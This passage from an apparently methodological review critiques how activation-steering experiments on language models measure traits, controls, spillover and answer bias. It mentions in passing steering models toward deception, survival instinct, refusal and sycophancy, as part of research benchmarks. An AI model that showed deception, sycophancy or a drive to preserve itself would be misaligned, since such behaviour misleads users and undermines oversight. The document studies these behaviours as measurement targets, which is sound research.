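Bas and Novak measured trait expression and answer quality for their 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They steered at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. Trait expression rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily from the start and approached zero at the largest coefficients. A minority of behaviours, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

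Quality was therefore falling while trait expression was still rising, so an experimenter who picks the coefficient with the highest trait score also gets lower-quality output.

Bas and Novak also compared steering with simply prompting the same model to show the behaviour. These are their average trait scores:

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
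| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence across all trials, compared with about 88 for prompted answers. Their relevance averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift dispositions but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life.

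The score of 90.8 for personality is hard to interpret as evidence of trait realization. It is the level under steering, not the change from the unsteered model, and a chat model may already be agreeable without steering. Coherence is averaged across all behaviours, so it can't show whether the answers behind the 90.8 made sense. The paper also contradicts itself about personality. It says that personality traits peak lower and decline sooner than persona archetypes in the dose sweep, but its category scores are much higher for personality.

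The evidence for the inverted U itself is stronger. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, found it in 1.4 million steered answers from three small models. Their judge model labelled each answer as under-steered if the concept was missing, successful if the answer was coherent and showed the concept, and over-steered if it no longer addressed the prompt coherently. As steering strength increased, under-steered answers steadily became less common and over-steered answers more common, while the success rate rose and then fell. Unlike Bas and Novak, they left out cases in which the unsteered model already showed the concept. Across all strengths, only 11% to 23% of answers were successful, depending on the model and the type of vector. The range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts, so a range that works for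 extraversion may not work for neuroticism.

### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency from its efficacy. Potency depends on the dose needed to produce an effect, and they usually measure it by the EC50, the dose that produces half the drug's maximum effect. Efficacy is the size of that maximum effect. A painkiller that works at 5 milligrams is more potent than one that needs 200, but the second may relieve worse pain.

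The potency of a steering vector is weak evidence about a trait. Dividing v by ten raises the EC50 tenfold without changing the model. On two of their models, Fan and colleagues needed coefficients about 20 times larger for directions from a trained classifier than for differences in means. Efficacy is more informative if we measure it only on coherent answers. A direction that realizes extraversion should be able to make a model noticeably more outgoing while its answers remain coherent.

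Pinto uses the distinction to compare chat with agents, in models steered toward or away from refusing requests. For each setting, Pinto fits an S-shaped curve with a starting level, a final level, a steepness and a midpoint. The potency shift is the difference between the midpoints. Pinto separately measures whether the output at a given dose is still coherent, and calls this coherent efficacy.

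Pinto fitted eight pairs of curves from six models and set two pairs aside as unreliable. Five of the other six showed a clear potency shift. Llama 3.1 8B needed a higher dose as an agent than in chat, while OLMo-2 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B (in both directions) needed a lower one. When Pinto steered Qwen toward refusing, the midpoint was 33.0 in chat and 20.6 as an agent. The final levels of the curves hardly differed between settings, but similar final levels don't establish equal efficacy, because a fitted plateau can lie at doses where few answers are usable. When Pinto steered OLMo away from refusing, the final levels were identical, but the effect achievable with coherent output differed by 0.178 on a scale from 0 to 1.

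Holding coherence fixed is a more direct way to measure coherent efficacy. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches for the coefficient at which each steering method reaches an average coherence of 80 out of 100, and compares trait scores there. The comparison depends on what the judge counts as coherent. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), the judge is instructed to ignore other traits and whether the answer is correct, but to give rambling answers a score of 50. That could be a problem for extraversion, because steering that succeeds in making answers more talkative may also make them ramble.

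### When broken answers disappear from the data

Experimenters often drop answers they can't score. Bas and Novak treated an item as missing if GPT-4.1 refused to judge it or put less than a quarter of its probability on numbers. The missing items probably include some of the most garbled answers, so the remaining answers may not be representative.

Suppose an experimenter presents "Am the life of the party" in 100 different wordings. Without steering, the model answers 3 to 60 of them and 5 to the other 40, an average of 3.8. A strong dose changes none of these ratings, but it turns 50 of the 3s and 10 of the 5s into gibberish. What the experimenter reports now depends on how they handle the 60 broken answers:

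- Dropping them leaves ten 3s and thirty 5s, so the average appears to rise to 4.5.
- Scoring them as a neutral 3 gives 3.6, so the average appears to fall.
- Comparing only the 40 surviving wordings with their own unsteered ratings gives 4.5 both times, which correctly shows no change in those wordings.
- Trying the most extreme values, all 1s and then all 5s, gives averages from 2.4 to 4.8. The original 3.8 lies inside that range, so the data don't establish a change in either direction.

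Pinto steered OLMo-2 7B to refuse as an agent and recorded a response of 0.995 at a dose of 30, where 23% of answers were coherent. At a dose of 43, the response was about zero, but only 2 of the 200 answers were coherent. In chat, none of the 200 were, so the chat data had no value at that dose. The fitting procedure also gave the two coherent agent answers the greatest possible weight, because it replaced their undefined uncertainty with the smallest value allowed. The fitted agent curve sloped downward, with a midpoint at 37, and the potency shift was +20.4. Pinto also calculated the shift using the dose at which the observed responses first crossed 0.5, and got −3.6. Pinto excluded the case, even though it was the largest positive shift in the study.

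It helps to show which answers are invalid. Frising and Balcells shaded them grey in their plots, and Pinto treated coherence as an outcome and fitted a separate curve to it.

### Does breakdown count against a trait?

A direction could carry extraversion and still make the model incoherent, rather than more extraverted, at high steering strength, because real causes often do harm in excess. An insulin overdose can make a person confused and then unconscious, but that is no reason to doubt that insulin regulates blood sugar. Steering is also a crude way to raise a trait, since it usually adds the same vector at every token, whatever the model is doing.

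The steering strength at which a model becomes incoherent also depends on factors unrelated to the trait. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors computed from more examples worked at higher coefficients, presumably because they contained less noise. *Persona Dosing* (2026) compares a calibrated form of steering with ordinary difference-in-means steering on 17 combinations of trait and target level in a Llama model. Three judge models rated the answers from calibrated steering 11.7 to 16.1 points more coherent, with no clear difference in how closely the two methods hit the target. If the same level of a trait can come with more or less incoherence, the steering method is at least partly responsible for it.

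A trait effect that appears only at steering strengths where the output breaks down can be explained without a trait. Suppose the extraversion score is flat up to α = 8 and jumps at α = 10, where half the answers are garbled. If the answers lost to garbling were unrepresentative, losing them could explain the jump. The judge could also be reacting to stray words. When Fan and colleagues over-steered a model toward emojis, it answered "What is machine learning?" with a string of emojis. A model steered too hard toward extraversion might similarly repeat words about parties and friends, and a judge that looked only for signs of extraversion might give it a high score. General damage might also disrupt whatever normally keeps the model's ratings moderate.

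The effect is much more persuasive if it begins at doses where answers are about as coherent as they are without steering, and grows from there. Pinto used a more lenient check, whether the response reached its midpoint at a lower dose than the one at which coherence had half collapsed. It did in nine of the ten curves Pinto checked, and the data were inconclusive for the tenth. Coherence is still only a minimum requirement, because a dose can leave the text fluent but still be tens of times larger than the differences that arise naturally in the model's activations.

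### Fixing the coherent range in advance

An experimenter who chooses the range of doses after seeing the trait scores can end the curve wherever it looks best. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest dose at which the model does not clearly degenerate, then searching the smaller doses for the strongest effect that keeps damage within a set limit. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), which steers single neurons, computes both ends of the range before any intervention. Coherent control is possible only if the dose that changes the behaviour is smaller than the dose that collapses the output, so some neurons have no usable range.

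Using separate data for tuning and testing also helps. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, tuned each coefficient on half of the questions and kept it fixed for the test. However, 12% to 15% of the test questions were also used in tuning. The study also selected coefficients for the largest effect relative to random vectors and ignored signs of degradation, so it could have chosen coefficients that were too high.

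Requiring no damage at all would be too strict. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma models and found that the intended effect and the side effects generally grew together. An experimenter therefore has to decide how much damage is acceptable. For an extraversion questionnaire, the procedure could look like this:

1. Choose limits, such as at least 95% valid ratings and a coherence score within five points of the unsteered model's.
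2. Increase the dose in both directions on items and tasks that will not be part of the test, and record only validity, coherence and relevance.
3. Set the range separately for each model, vector and task format, since a dose that leaves ratings intact may ruin a long conversation.
4. Fix the range, the doses to test within it and the treatment of invalid answers, and only then look at trait scores.

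Different vectors will have different ranges. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) therefore compares the total change in score across each behaviour's range instead of the change per unit of α. It makes these comparisons only within one model.

Experimenters should still report results from doses outside the range, because the cut-off can change the conclusion. Pinto's main analysis included doses above the reliability limit and gave a potency shift of +1.01 for Llama, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 1.27. Without those doses, the shift was +1.35, but the interval widened to between −0.03 and 1.59, which includes zero.

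## Is the effect specific to the trait direction?

Suppose that adding an extraversion vector raises the extraversion score at a dose where the answers are still coherent. The effect could be unspecific in two ways, and either can occur without the other. Other vectors might raise the score just as much, in which case this one would have no special connection to extraversion. Or the vector might also change agreeableness, neuroticism and other traits, which would make it doubtful that it represents extraversion specifically.

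### Three kinds of control direction

The simplest comparison is with matched random controls, random vectors of the same length added at the same layer. They show how much a push of that size in a random direction changes the score. A trait vector can easily have a larger effect than these controls, however, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction, including those that the later layers respond to most.

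Label-shuffled controls are stricter. Researchers take the same pairs of outgoing and reserved responses, swap the two labels in each pair with probability one half, and subtract one group's average from the other's. The resulting vector comes from the same texts and procedure, but has no systematic tendency to point from reserved to outgoing.

The strictest kind takes account of how much each vector disturbs the model. Vectors of equal length can differ greatly in this, since later layers amplify some directions and nearly ignore others. Researchers measure the disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before steering, p₀, and after it, p:

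KL = Σ p₀(x)·log[p₀(x)/p(x)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens x. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) note in *SteerCheck* that for a small coefficient α, the sum is about ½α²·vᵀFv, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is 16 for the trait vector and 1 for a random vector of the same length, the random vector needs four times the coefficient to change the predictions by the same amount. Researchers make this adjustment using prompts unrelated to the trait, so that the trait score doesn't affect it.

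*How Far Can You Steer?* used all three controls on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct, but none of the Big Five traits. It compared the real direction with 20 controls of each kind at each of 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and dose, all fixed in advance. The real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), while each kind of control averaged less than 0.005.

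The near-zero averages are weaker evidence than they look. At small doses, a random vector is about as likely to lower the probability as to raise it. If half of the controls raised the probability by 0.2 and the other half lowered it by 0.2, their average would also be zero. It is more informative to ask how often the real direction beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls:

| Control | Share of the 109 combinations in which the real direction beat the 97.5th percentile |
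|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 96% |
| Random, equal KL divergence | 84% |
| Label-shuffled | 72.5% |

With only 20 controls, the 97.5th percentile is just below the strongest control, which another random vector would beat about once in 21 tries. The real directions therefore did far better than chance against all three. But at least one label-shuffled vector did about as well as the real one in more than a quarter of the combinations, and in almost half of those on Llama 3.1 8B.

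### How close can a control come to the real direction?

Luo and colleagues built a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B and compared it with 320 random vectors, 320 label-shuffled vectors and 320 vectors drawn from the eight directions along which activations varied most, all with the same KL divergence. The real vector shifted the difference between the logits of the two answers by 4.23. None of the random vectors shifted it as much, but four of the label-shuffled vectors shifted it more.

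All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. These four had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with the real vector, and a quarter of all the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5.

This happens because the difference within each pair has a part that all pairs share and a part specific to that pair. Shuffling gives each difference a random sign, so the shared parts cancel only partly. With n pairs, the remainders of the shared and specific parts both typically grow in proportion to √n, so adding more pairs doesn't change the ratio between them. Many shuffled vectors are therefore diluted copies of the real direction or its opposite. A trait vector that doesn't clearly outperform them may still be a good one, and researchers who use this control should report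 the cosines between the shuffled vectors and the real one. It is possible to outperform the controls, since a vector that made models continue English text in French did better than every kind of control in two models.

Pooling all 960 controls, Luo and colleagues also recorded how the effect grew with the cosine:

| Cosine with the real vector | Effect, as a share of the real vector's |
|---|---|
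| about 0 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The exact opposite of the real vector shifted the logit difference by −3.90, so the direction clearly mattered. But a vector 73 degrees away from the real one produced nearly three quarters of its effect, and the random vectors alone averaged 26.5% of it. The random vectors' first-order effects should cancel, so their average probably reflects a general tendency for almost any disturbance to make the model somewhat less sycophantic. In this test of one behaviour at one layer of one model, the real direction worked better than a random one, but it was far from the only direction that worked.

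### The non-identifiability argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no experiment on a model's outputs could single out one vector. Their argument starts from the approximation behind the dose-response curve, that a small dose changes the logits by αJv:

1. Suppose there is a vector w that has no first-order effect on the logits, so that Jw = 0.
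2. Then J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv, so v and v + w have the same first-order effect.
3. The same is true of v + βw for every number β, which gives infinitely many vectors with the same effect.
4. Such a w exists whenever the rank of J, the number of independent directions that affect the logits, is smaller than the dimension of the activations.

For example, suppose the logits depend only on the first two coordinates of a three-dimensional activation. Then (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 20) have the same effect on the logits, although their cosine similarity is only 0.24.

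J differs from prompt to prompt, so a w that is invisible on one prompt might have an effect on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that different prompts are likely to share most of their invisible directions, in which case testing more prompts would not settle the matter.

The algebra is correct, but "non-identifiable" overstates what it shows. The outputs still determine Jv, and exactly one of the vectors with that effect is the shortest, which in the example is (3, 4, 0). An experimenter cannot tell from the outputs whether a vector includes an inert component, but this does not make the active component arbitrary. The argument also uses only the outputs, whereas researchers who steer a model can observe its activations too and check whether they naturally vary along w.

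The number of invisible directions is also uncertain. J has one row per vocabulary token, far more rows than the activations have dimensions, so its rank could equal the number of dimensions, which would leave no invisible directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of the space is invisible, but they base this on how activations vary across 200 prompts. With one activation per prompt, the activations can vary in at most 199 independent directions. Their method would therefore count at least 90% of the 2,048 dimensions they give for one model, and at least 95% of the 4,096 for the other, as invisible even if the later layers responded to all of them. They acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimate matches the null space of J.

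### Do their experiments show that the vector is arbitrary?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the argument on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they computed v as a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts. They then compared steering by v with steering by v plus a random unit vector perpendicular to it, using 100 new prompts and separate classifiers to score the text. The average Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. They treat anything below 0.2 as negligible.

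A small d here does not show that v is arbitrary, because the sum still contains all of v. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 gives a vector whose cosine with v is 0.995. Even if the added vector were as long as v, the result would show only that v still works with noise added. Showing that v is replaceable would require using the random vector instead of v, as the matched random controls do.

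The logits provide a better check, because for this test Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added perpendicular vector as long as v. If most directions had little effect on the model's output, adding this vector should have changed the logits very little. It changed them by 85% to 105% as much as v did in Qwen, and by 54% to 84% as much in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector did, with a ratio between 0.47 and 0.73. But replacing v also moves the activation further. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have endpoints √2 apart, so if the model were equally sensitive in all directions, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Four of Qwen's five ratios are between 0.71 and 0.73, and the fifth is 0.67.

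Finding no difference between v and v + w is informative only if v itself has a substantial effect. If v raises politeness by 2 standard deviations over the unsteered model, a difference of 0.12 between v and v + w is small, but if v raises it by only 0.15, the same difference is almost as large as the whole effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but they show the shifts as curves and do not relate the 0.2 threshold to the size of the shifts.

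One of their comparisons suggests that some effects were weak. They computed a second vector for each trait, along the axis on which activations varied most, and found that it steered about as well as the first (all d < 0.27). For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. If both had strong effects on sentiment, they would probably push it in opposite directions. Their similar results are easier to explain if neither vector moved the score much.

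Equivalence did not always hold, either. When the researchers tried 50 perpendicular vectors for each trait and model, the average d exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten cases. In a test across prompt types, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used for extraction. The researchers attribute this to higher variance in the classifier scores, but higher variance should make Cohen's d smaller.

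Luo and colleagues provide stronger evidence that different vectors can have the same effect, since their controls replaced the real vector. The null-space argument may help explain their result. If a vector has a cosine of 0.3 with v and the rest of it is nearly inert, it disturbs the model little, so it needs a larger coefficient to match the KL divergence. The larger coefficient restores much of the missing push along v. Kocielnik and colleagues likewise found several separable components that could each move the same kind of self-report or behaviour. So a trait vector can be highly effective without being *the* direction of the trait, and success against controls could support at most the claim that it is a direction that carries extraversion, among other things.

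### Spillover between the Big Five

A vector that outperforms every control may still not do what its name implies. Luo and colleagues tested their directions on new questions. The answers improved when the user was wrong, but in three of four combinations of model and measure, they got worse when the user was right, as we would expect if the vector made the model contradict people.

For personality, the equivalent test is to steer one trait and measure all five. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, did this with Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. They steered each model toward and away from each trait, asked it interview-style questions from a Big Five inventory, and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers from 1 to 5. The effect is the score when steering toward the trait minus the score when steering away from it, so it can be at most 4.

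Steering with the original vectors changed some other trait at least as much as the intended one in eight of ten cases. In Llama, the extraversion vector raised extraversion by 3.0 and lowered neuroticism by 3.1. In Ministral, the neuroticism vector raised neuroticism by 0.7 and lowered extraversion by 1.2.

Some of the original vectors had cosines above 0.5 with one another, so overlap might seem a sufficient explanation. To remove it, Bhandari and colleagues turned all five vectors away from one another until every pair was perpendicular. With only two vectors 60 degrees apart, this method would turn each by 15 degrees. Afterwards, no cosine exceeded 10⁻⁸, and the new vectors kept 83% to 94% of the original signal. These are the effects in Llama after the change:

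| Vector added | Effect on extraversion | Effect on agreeableness | Effect on conscientiousness | Effect on neuroticism | Effect on openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | **3.00** | 1.25 | −0.38 | −2.50 | 1.88 |
| Agreeableness | 2.44 | **3.67** | 2.78 | −3.11 | 2.89 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.11 | 2.56 | **2.89** | −2.00 | 1.44 |
| Neuroticism | −1.63 | −3.13 | −2.50 | **3.25** | −1.38 |
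| Openness | 3.00 | 2.70 | 1.90 | −3.00 | **2.90** |

The openness vector still changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than openness. Making the vectors perpendicular helped a little. The intended trait now changed most in eight of the ten cases across the two models, but in those eight the largest side effect was still 82% to 96% as large as the intended change. Fluency also declined, most of all for extraversion.

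Bhandari and colleagues interpret the pattern as movement along a broader social axis. Openness and agreeableness vectors raise every desirable trait and lower neuroticism, as a vector for being pleasant and positive would. The judge may also contribute, if it rates a cheerful answer as open, kind and organized. But a single axis cannot explain the whole table, because the extraversion vector hardly affects conscientiousness and the conscientiousness vector makes the model less extraverted. Some spillover is also compatible with trait realization, since Big Five scores correlate among people too. But when neuroticism falls nearly as far as extraversion rises, we cannot tell from the higher extraversion score whether the vector acts on extraversion, neuroticism or something more general.

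### Why perpendicular vectors can have the same effects

Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends only on the vectors, but their effects also depend on what the rest of the model does with them. For a small dose, the score of trait t changes by about

α·(g_t · v)

where g_t is the gradient of the score, the direction in activation space in which that score rises fastest. For the openness vector to leave extraversion alone, it must be perpendicular to extraversion's *gradient*. Being perpendicular to the extraversion *vector* is a different condition.

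Suppose the vectors for openness and extraversion are perpendicular, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the gradients of the openness and extraversion scores are (1, 0) and (0.9, 1). Steering toward openness then raises extraversion by 0.9 per unit of dose, nearly as much as the extraversion vector does. The vector (1, −0.9) raises openness by 1 per unit and leaves extraversion unchanged, but it is not perpendicular to the extraversion vector, so separating two effects can require vectors that overlap.

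Experiments confirm that cosines are a poor guide to side effects. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* reports a cosine of −0.017 between its same-layer vectors for risk-taking and eagerness to use tools. Both made the model ask the user for help less often, by about half a standard deviation, though only the second made it use other tools more. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, 1,176 measurements of how steering one behaviour affected another had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the cosines between their directions, or 0.04 if signs are ignored. Side effects can also be small when vectors are similar. *PERSONA* reports a correlation of 0.60 between its vectors for being nervous and being careless, but steering toward nervousness changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness.

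To let users set several traits at once, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, use a method that takes the rest of the model partly into account. For the first trait, they train a linear classifier to distinguish high from low examples and use its weights as the steering vector. For the next, they train the classifier on a mixture of normal activations and activations already steered by the first vector at random strengths. Those random shifts do not help predict the second trait, so the classifier learns to ignore them. The later vectors have much smaller cosines with the earlier ones, although the method does not explicitly project out the overlap.

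They tested the method on Llama 3 8B by aiming for high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness together. The model wrote short answers to a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
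| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Training in sequence clearly made the vectors easier to combine. But these scores do not show that each vector moves only one trait, because all three were active at once. Bhandari and colleagues found that steering toward neuroticism lowered agreeableness by about as much as it raised neuroticism, so part of this profile could come from spillover between traits in the intended direction. One of the sample answers also suggests a broader change. When asked an openness item about having few artistic interests, the steered model called itself "a total diva" and did not mention art.

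Single-trait vectors also may not contain everything needed for a combination of traits. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* extracted directions for pairs of traits and found that the two single-trait directions only partly reproduced them. To find out whether an extraversion slider controls extraversion in particular, researchers would have to move it alone, score all five traits as Bhandari and colleagues did, and compare the resulting profile with the one a general cheerfulness vector produces. If the profiles are the same, the experiment gives no reason to call the slider extraversion.

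## How can a trait effect be told apart from a bias toward certain answers?

An extraversion vector can raise the extraversion score more than every control direction does, but only because it makes the digit 5 more probable. Few random vectors strongly favour one digit, so a vector that does would easily outperform them. To rule this out, researchers keep the vector and steering strength fixed and change how the model has to express its answer.

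### Scoring the two kinds of item separately

Suppose a model gives each of the five ratings a probability of 0.2, and steering pushes it toward high numbers by t = 1, as in the earlier example. The push is the same whatever the item says, so the average ratings of "Am the life of the party" and "Don't talk a lot" both rise from 3 to 4.45. The second item is reverse-scored, so its rating becomes 6 − 4.45 = 1.55. The scale score is the average of 4.45 and 1.55, which is 3, the same as before steering.

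If steering had made the model more extraverted by the same amount, the raw ratings would be 4.45 and 1.55. Flipping would turn the 1.55 into 4.45, so the scale score would rise to 4.45.

A real vector may do both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each rating as the sum of a trait part, which changes sign on reverse-keyed items, and a bias part, which does not. If F is the average raw rating of the forward items and R that of the reverse-keyed ones, then on a five-point scale

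trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A steered model with F = 4.5 and R = 2.5 has a trait estimate of 4 and a bias of 0.5. The trait estimate is the same as the ordinary score on a balanced scale. Reporting F and R takes no extra work and also shows the bias.

The bias cancels only if half of the items are reverse-keyed. In the 50-item questionnaire that Frising and Balcells used, half of the extraversion items are reverse-keyed, but eight of the ten emotional stability items are. The same push toward high numbers would lower emotional stability from 3 to 2.13 and raise agreeableness, which has six forward-keyed items, to 3.29. Apparent spillover between traits could therefore come from a single token bias, because the traits have different proportions of reverse-keyed items.

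Kocielnik and colleagues used two questionnaires that differ greatly in how much a bias toward higher answers changes the score. From the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), they calculate a risk-taking score by adding extraversion and openness and subtracting the other three traits. By the standard key, raising every answer by one unit raises this score by only 0.38, whereas a one-unit change in all five traits toward greater risk-taking would raise it by 5. The other questionnaire, a 30-item risk scale called DOSPERT, has no reverse-keyed items, so raising every answer would raise its score by the full amount.

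### When items have unequal room to move

The cancellation also depends on where the model starts, since a score already near 5 can hardly rise. The table shows the effect of the same push toward high numbers on four invented models, none of which becomes more or less extraverted.

| Unsteered model | Forward item, raw | Reverse-keyed item, raw | Scale score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.00 → 4.45 | 3.00 → 4.45 | 3.00 → 3.00 |
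| Outgoing | 4.45 → 4.84 | 1.55 → 3.00 | 4.45 → 3.92 |
| Reserved | 1.55 → 3.00 | 4.45 → 4.84 | 1.55 → 2.08 |
| Neutral on forward items, firmly rejects reverse-keyed ones | 3.00 → 4.45 | 1.16 → 1.55 | 3.92 → 4.45 |

In the last row, token bias alone raises the score on a perfectly balanced scale by half a point. Chat models might well start out like this if they give middling ratings to items about liking parties and low ratings to items about being quiet. The formulas don't help here because they assume that the bias adds the same amount to every rating.

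The bias is still visible in the raw ratings, because the reverse-keyed item rises in every row and a trait effect would make it fall. But in the last row it rises by only 0.39, which could look like no change in a small study. Log-odds are safer because the push raises the log-odds of 5 against 1 by 4 for every item in the table, whatever its starting rating, so the two halves cancel exactly after flipping.

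### Agreement bias with and without steering

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 unsteered models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. People who rated the forward items high tended to rate the reverse-keyed items low, with correlations between the two averages ranging from −0.69 to −0.82. Across the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Under the researchers' equations, a correlation of ρ means that bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic variation between respondents, which is 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people.

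Five of the models gave the same number to every item. Without them the correlations were weaker but still positive. The bias ran toward high ratings in some models and low ratings in others, so a general tendency to please can't fully explain it. The open models were more biased than the ten proprietary ones, and steering research mostly uses open models because steering requires access to a model's activations.

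These percentages describe differences between models. If training has made all models about equally agreeable, the trait varies little between them, and bias can dominate even if each model has a stable level of agreeableness. The share of bias in a steering effect could also differ from 81%, because a vector could change the trait and leave the bias alone. Still, the bias is large enough to be a serious rival explanation, and high internal consistency doesn't rule it out. The models' answers reached a Cronbach's alpha (the usual index of how well items agree) of 0.85 to 0.96 on questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items, but consistency fell to about zero on balanced ones.

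The closest counterpart to reverse keying in steering research comes from work on sycophancy. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) built a vector meant to make Llama 3 8B less sycophantic by subtracting the model's average activation before agreeing from its average activation before disagreeing. Buchan then had the user take each side of 25 topics, claiming in one conversation that cats are better than dogs and in another that dogs are better than cats. On matters of taste, agreement fell by 92% for one side and 75% for the other, as it should in a less sycophantic model. But agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 20%, so the vector at least partly pushed the model toward disagreeing in general. Testing only the opposing false claims would have hidden this, because the unsteered model almost never agreed with them, leaving little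 agreement to reduce.

Buchan argues that the vector does not push equally against all agreement. Agreement fell by 89% for statements the model had accepted sycophantically and by only 14% for true ones, although the model had agreed with both more than 90% of the time. This argument is weaker than it seems, because agreement rates near 100% can hide large differences in log-odds. If the log-odds of agreeing are 5 for one statement and 15 for another, the model will agree with both in nearly all of 20 trials. Subtracting 6 from both reverses the first answer and has no visible effect on the second.

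### Relabelling the answers

Reverse-keyed items can't distinguish a push toward the digit 5 from a push toward agreeing, since 5 normally means strong agreement. Presenting each item a second time, with 1 as strong agreement, separates them. These are the raw ratings that each kind of effect would produce from a neutral start:

| Effect of the vector | Forward item, 5 = agree | Reverse-keyed item, 5 = agree | Forward item, 1 = agree | Reverse-keyed item, 1 = agree |
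|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push toward the digit 5 | 4.45 | 4.45 | 4.45 | 4.45 |
| Push toward agreeing | 4.45 | 4.45 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Trait or self-description | 4.45 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 4.45 |

Flipping the response scale changes the answers of unsteered models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that it moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after the answers had been mapped back to their meanings. That is 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is more than many steering effects.

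Flipping the scale for the whole questionnaire is not enough. Meyer and colleagues tried it, and consistency still depended almost entirely on the share of reverse-keyed items. This is expected, because a push toward 5 still moves all the answers together when every item has the same labels. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the labels for half of the items, which nobody has tested yet. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), a test of moral views, uses both labellings for its items and averages the results. Averaging removes a bias toward certain digits if the answers start near the middle of the scale, but it does not remove a bias toward agreeing.

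The position of an option can also affect a model's answers. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reverses the answer options of a depression questionnaire and renumbers them, so the highest number, 3, is last in both versions. A preference for the digit 3 and a preference for the last option then predict the same answers. To separate them, researchers have to vary order and labels independently. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this with lettered answers and found that steering often followed the original letter instead of the answer's meaning, though not on every dataset.

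Such results are easy to misread. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models about legal texts, first as a choice between two options ("Valid" or "Void") and then as questions such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concludes that in English the models favour the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. But for the "disagree" question, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the models had chosen "Void", although "no" to that question means that the clause is valid. When the "no" answers are compared with "Valid" choices instead, they are less common than expected in all five models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered "no" 1,390 times, against an expected 2,915. The counts therefore fit a tendency to reject the proposed answer better than a preference for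 one word. They would also fit a preference for the first option in the original choice, which would have inflated the baseline.

### Forced choice between statements

A push toward high ratings can't affect the result if the model chooses between statements instead of rating them, as Llama 3.3 70B did when Frising and Balcells had it pick five of ten. But their extraverted statements included "I make friends easily", and their introverted ones "I would describe my experiences as somewhat dull". A vector that makes the model describe itself more favourably would shift these choices too. Reverse-keyed items don't separate this bias from a trait effect, since either one would lead the model to endorse the flattering items and reject the unflattering ones.

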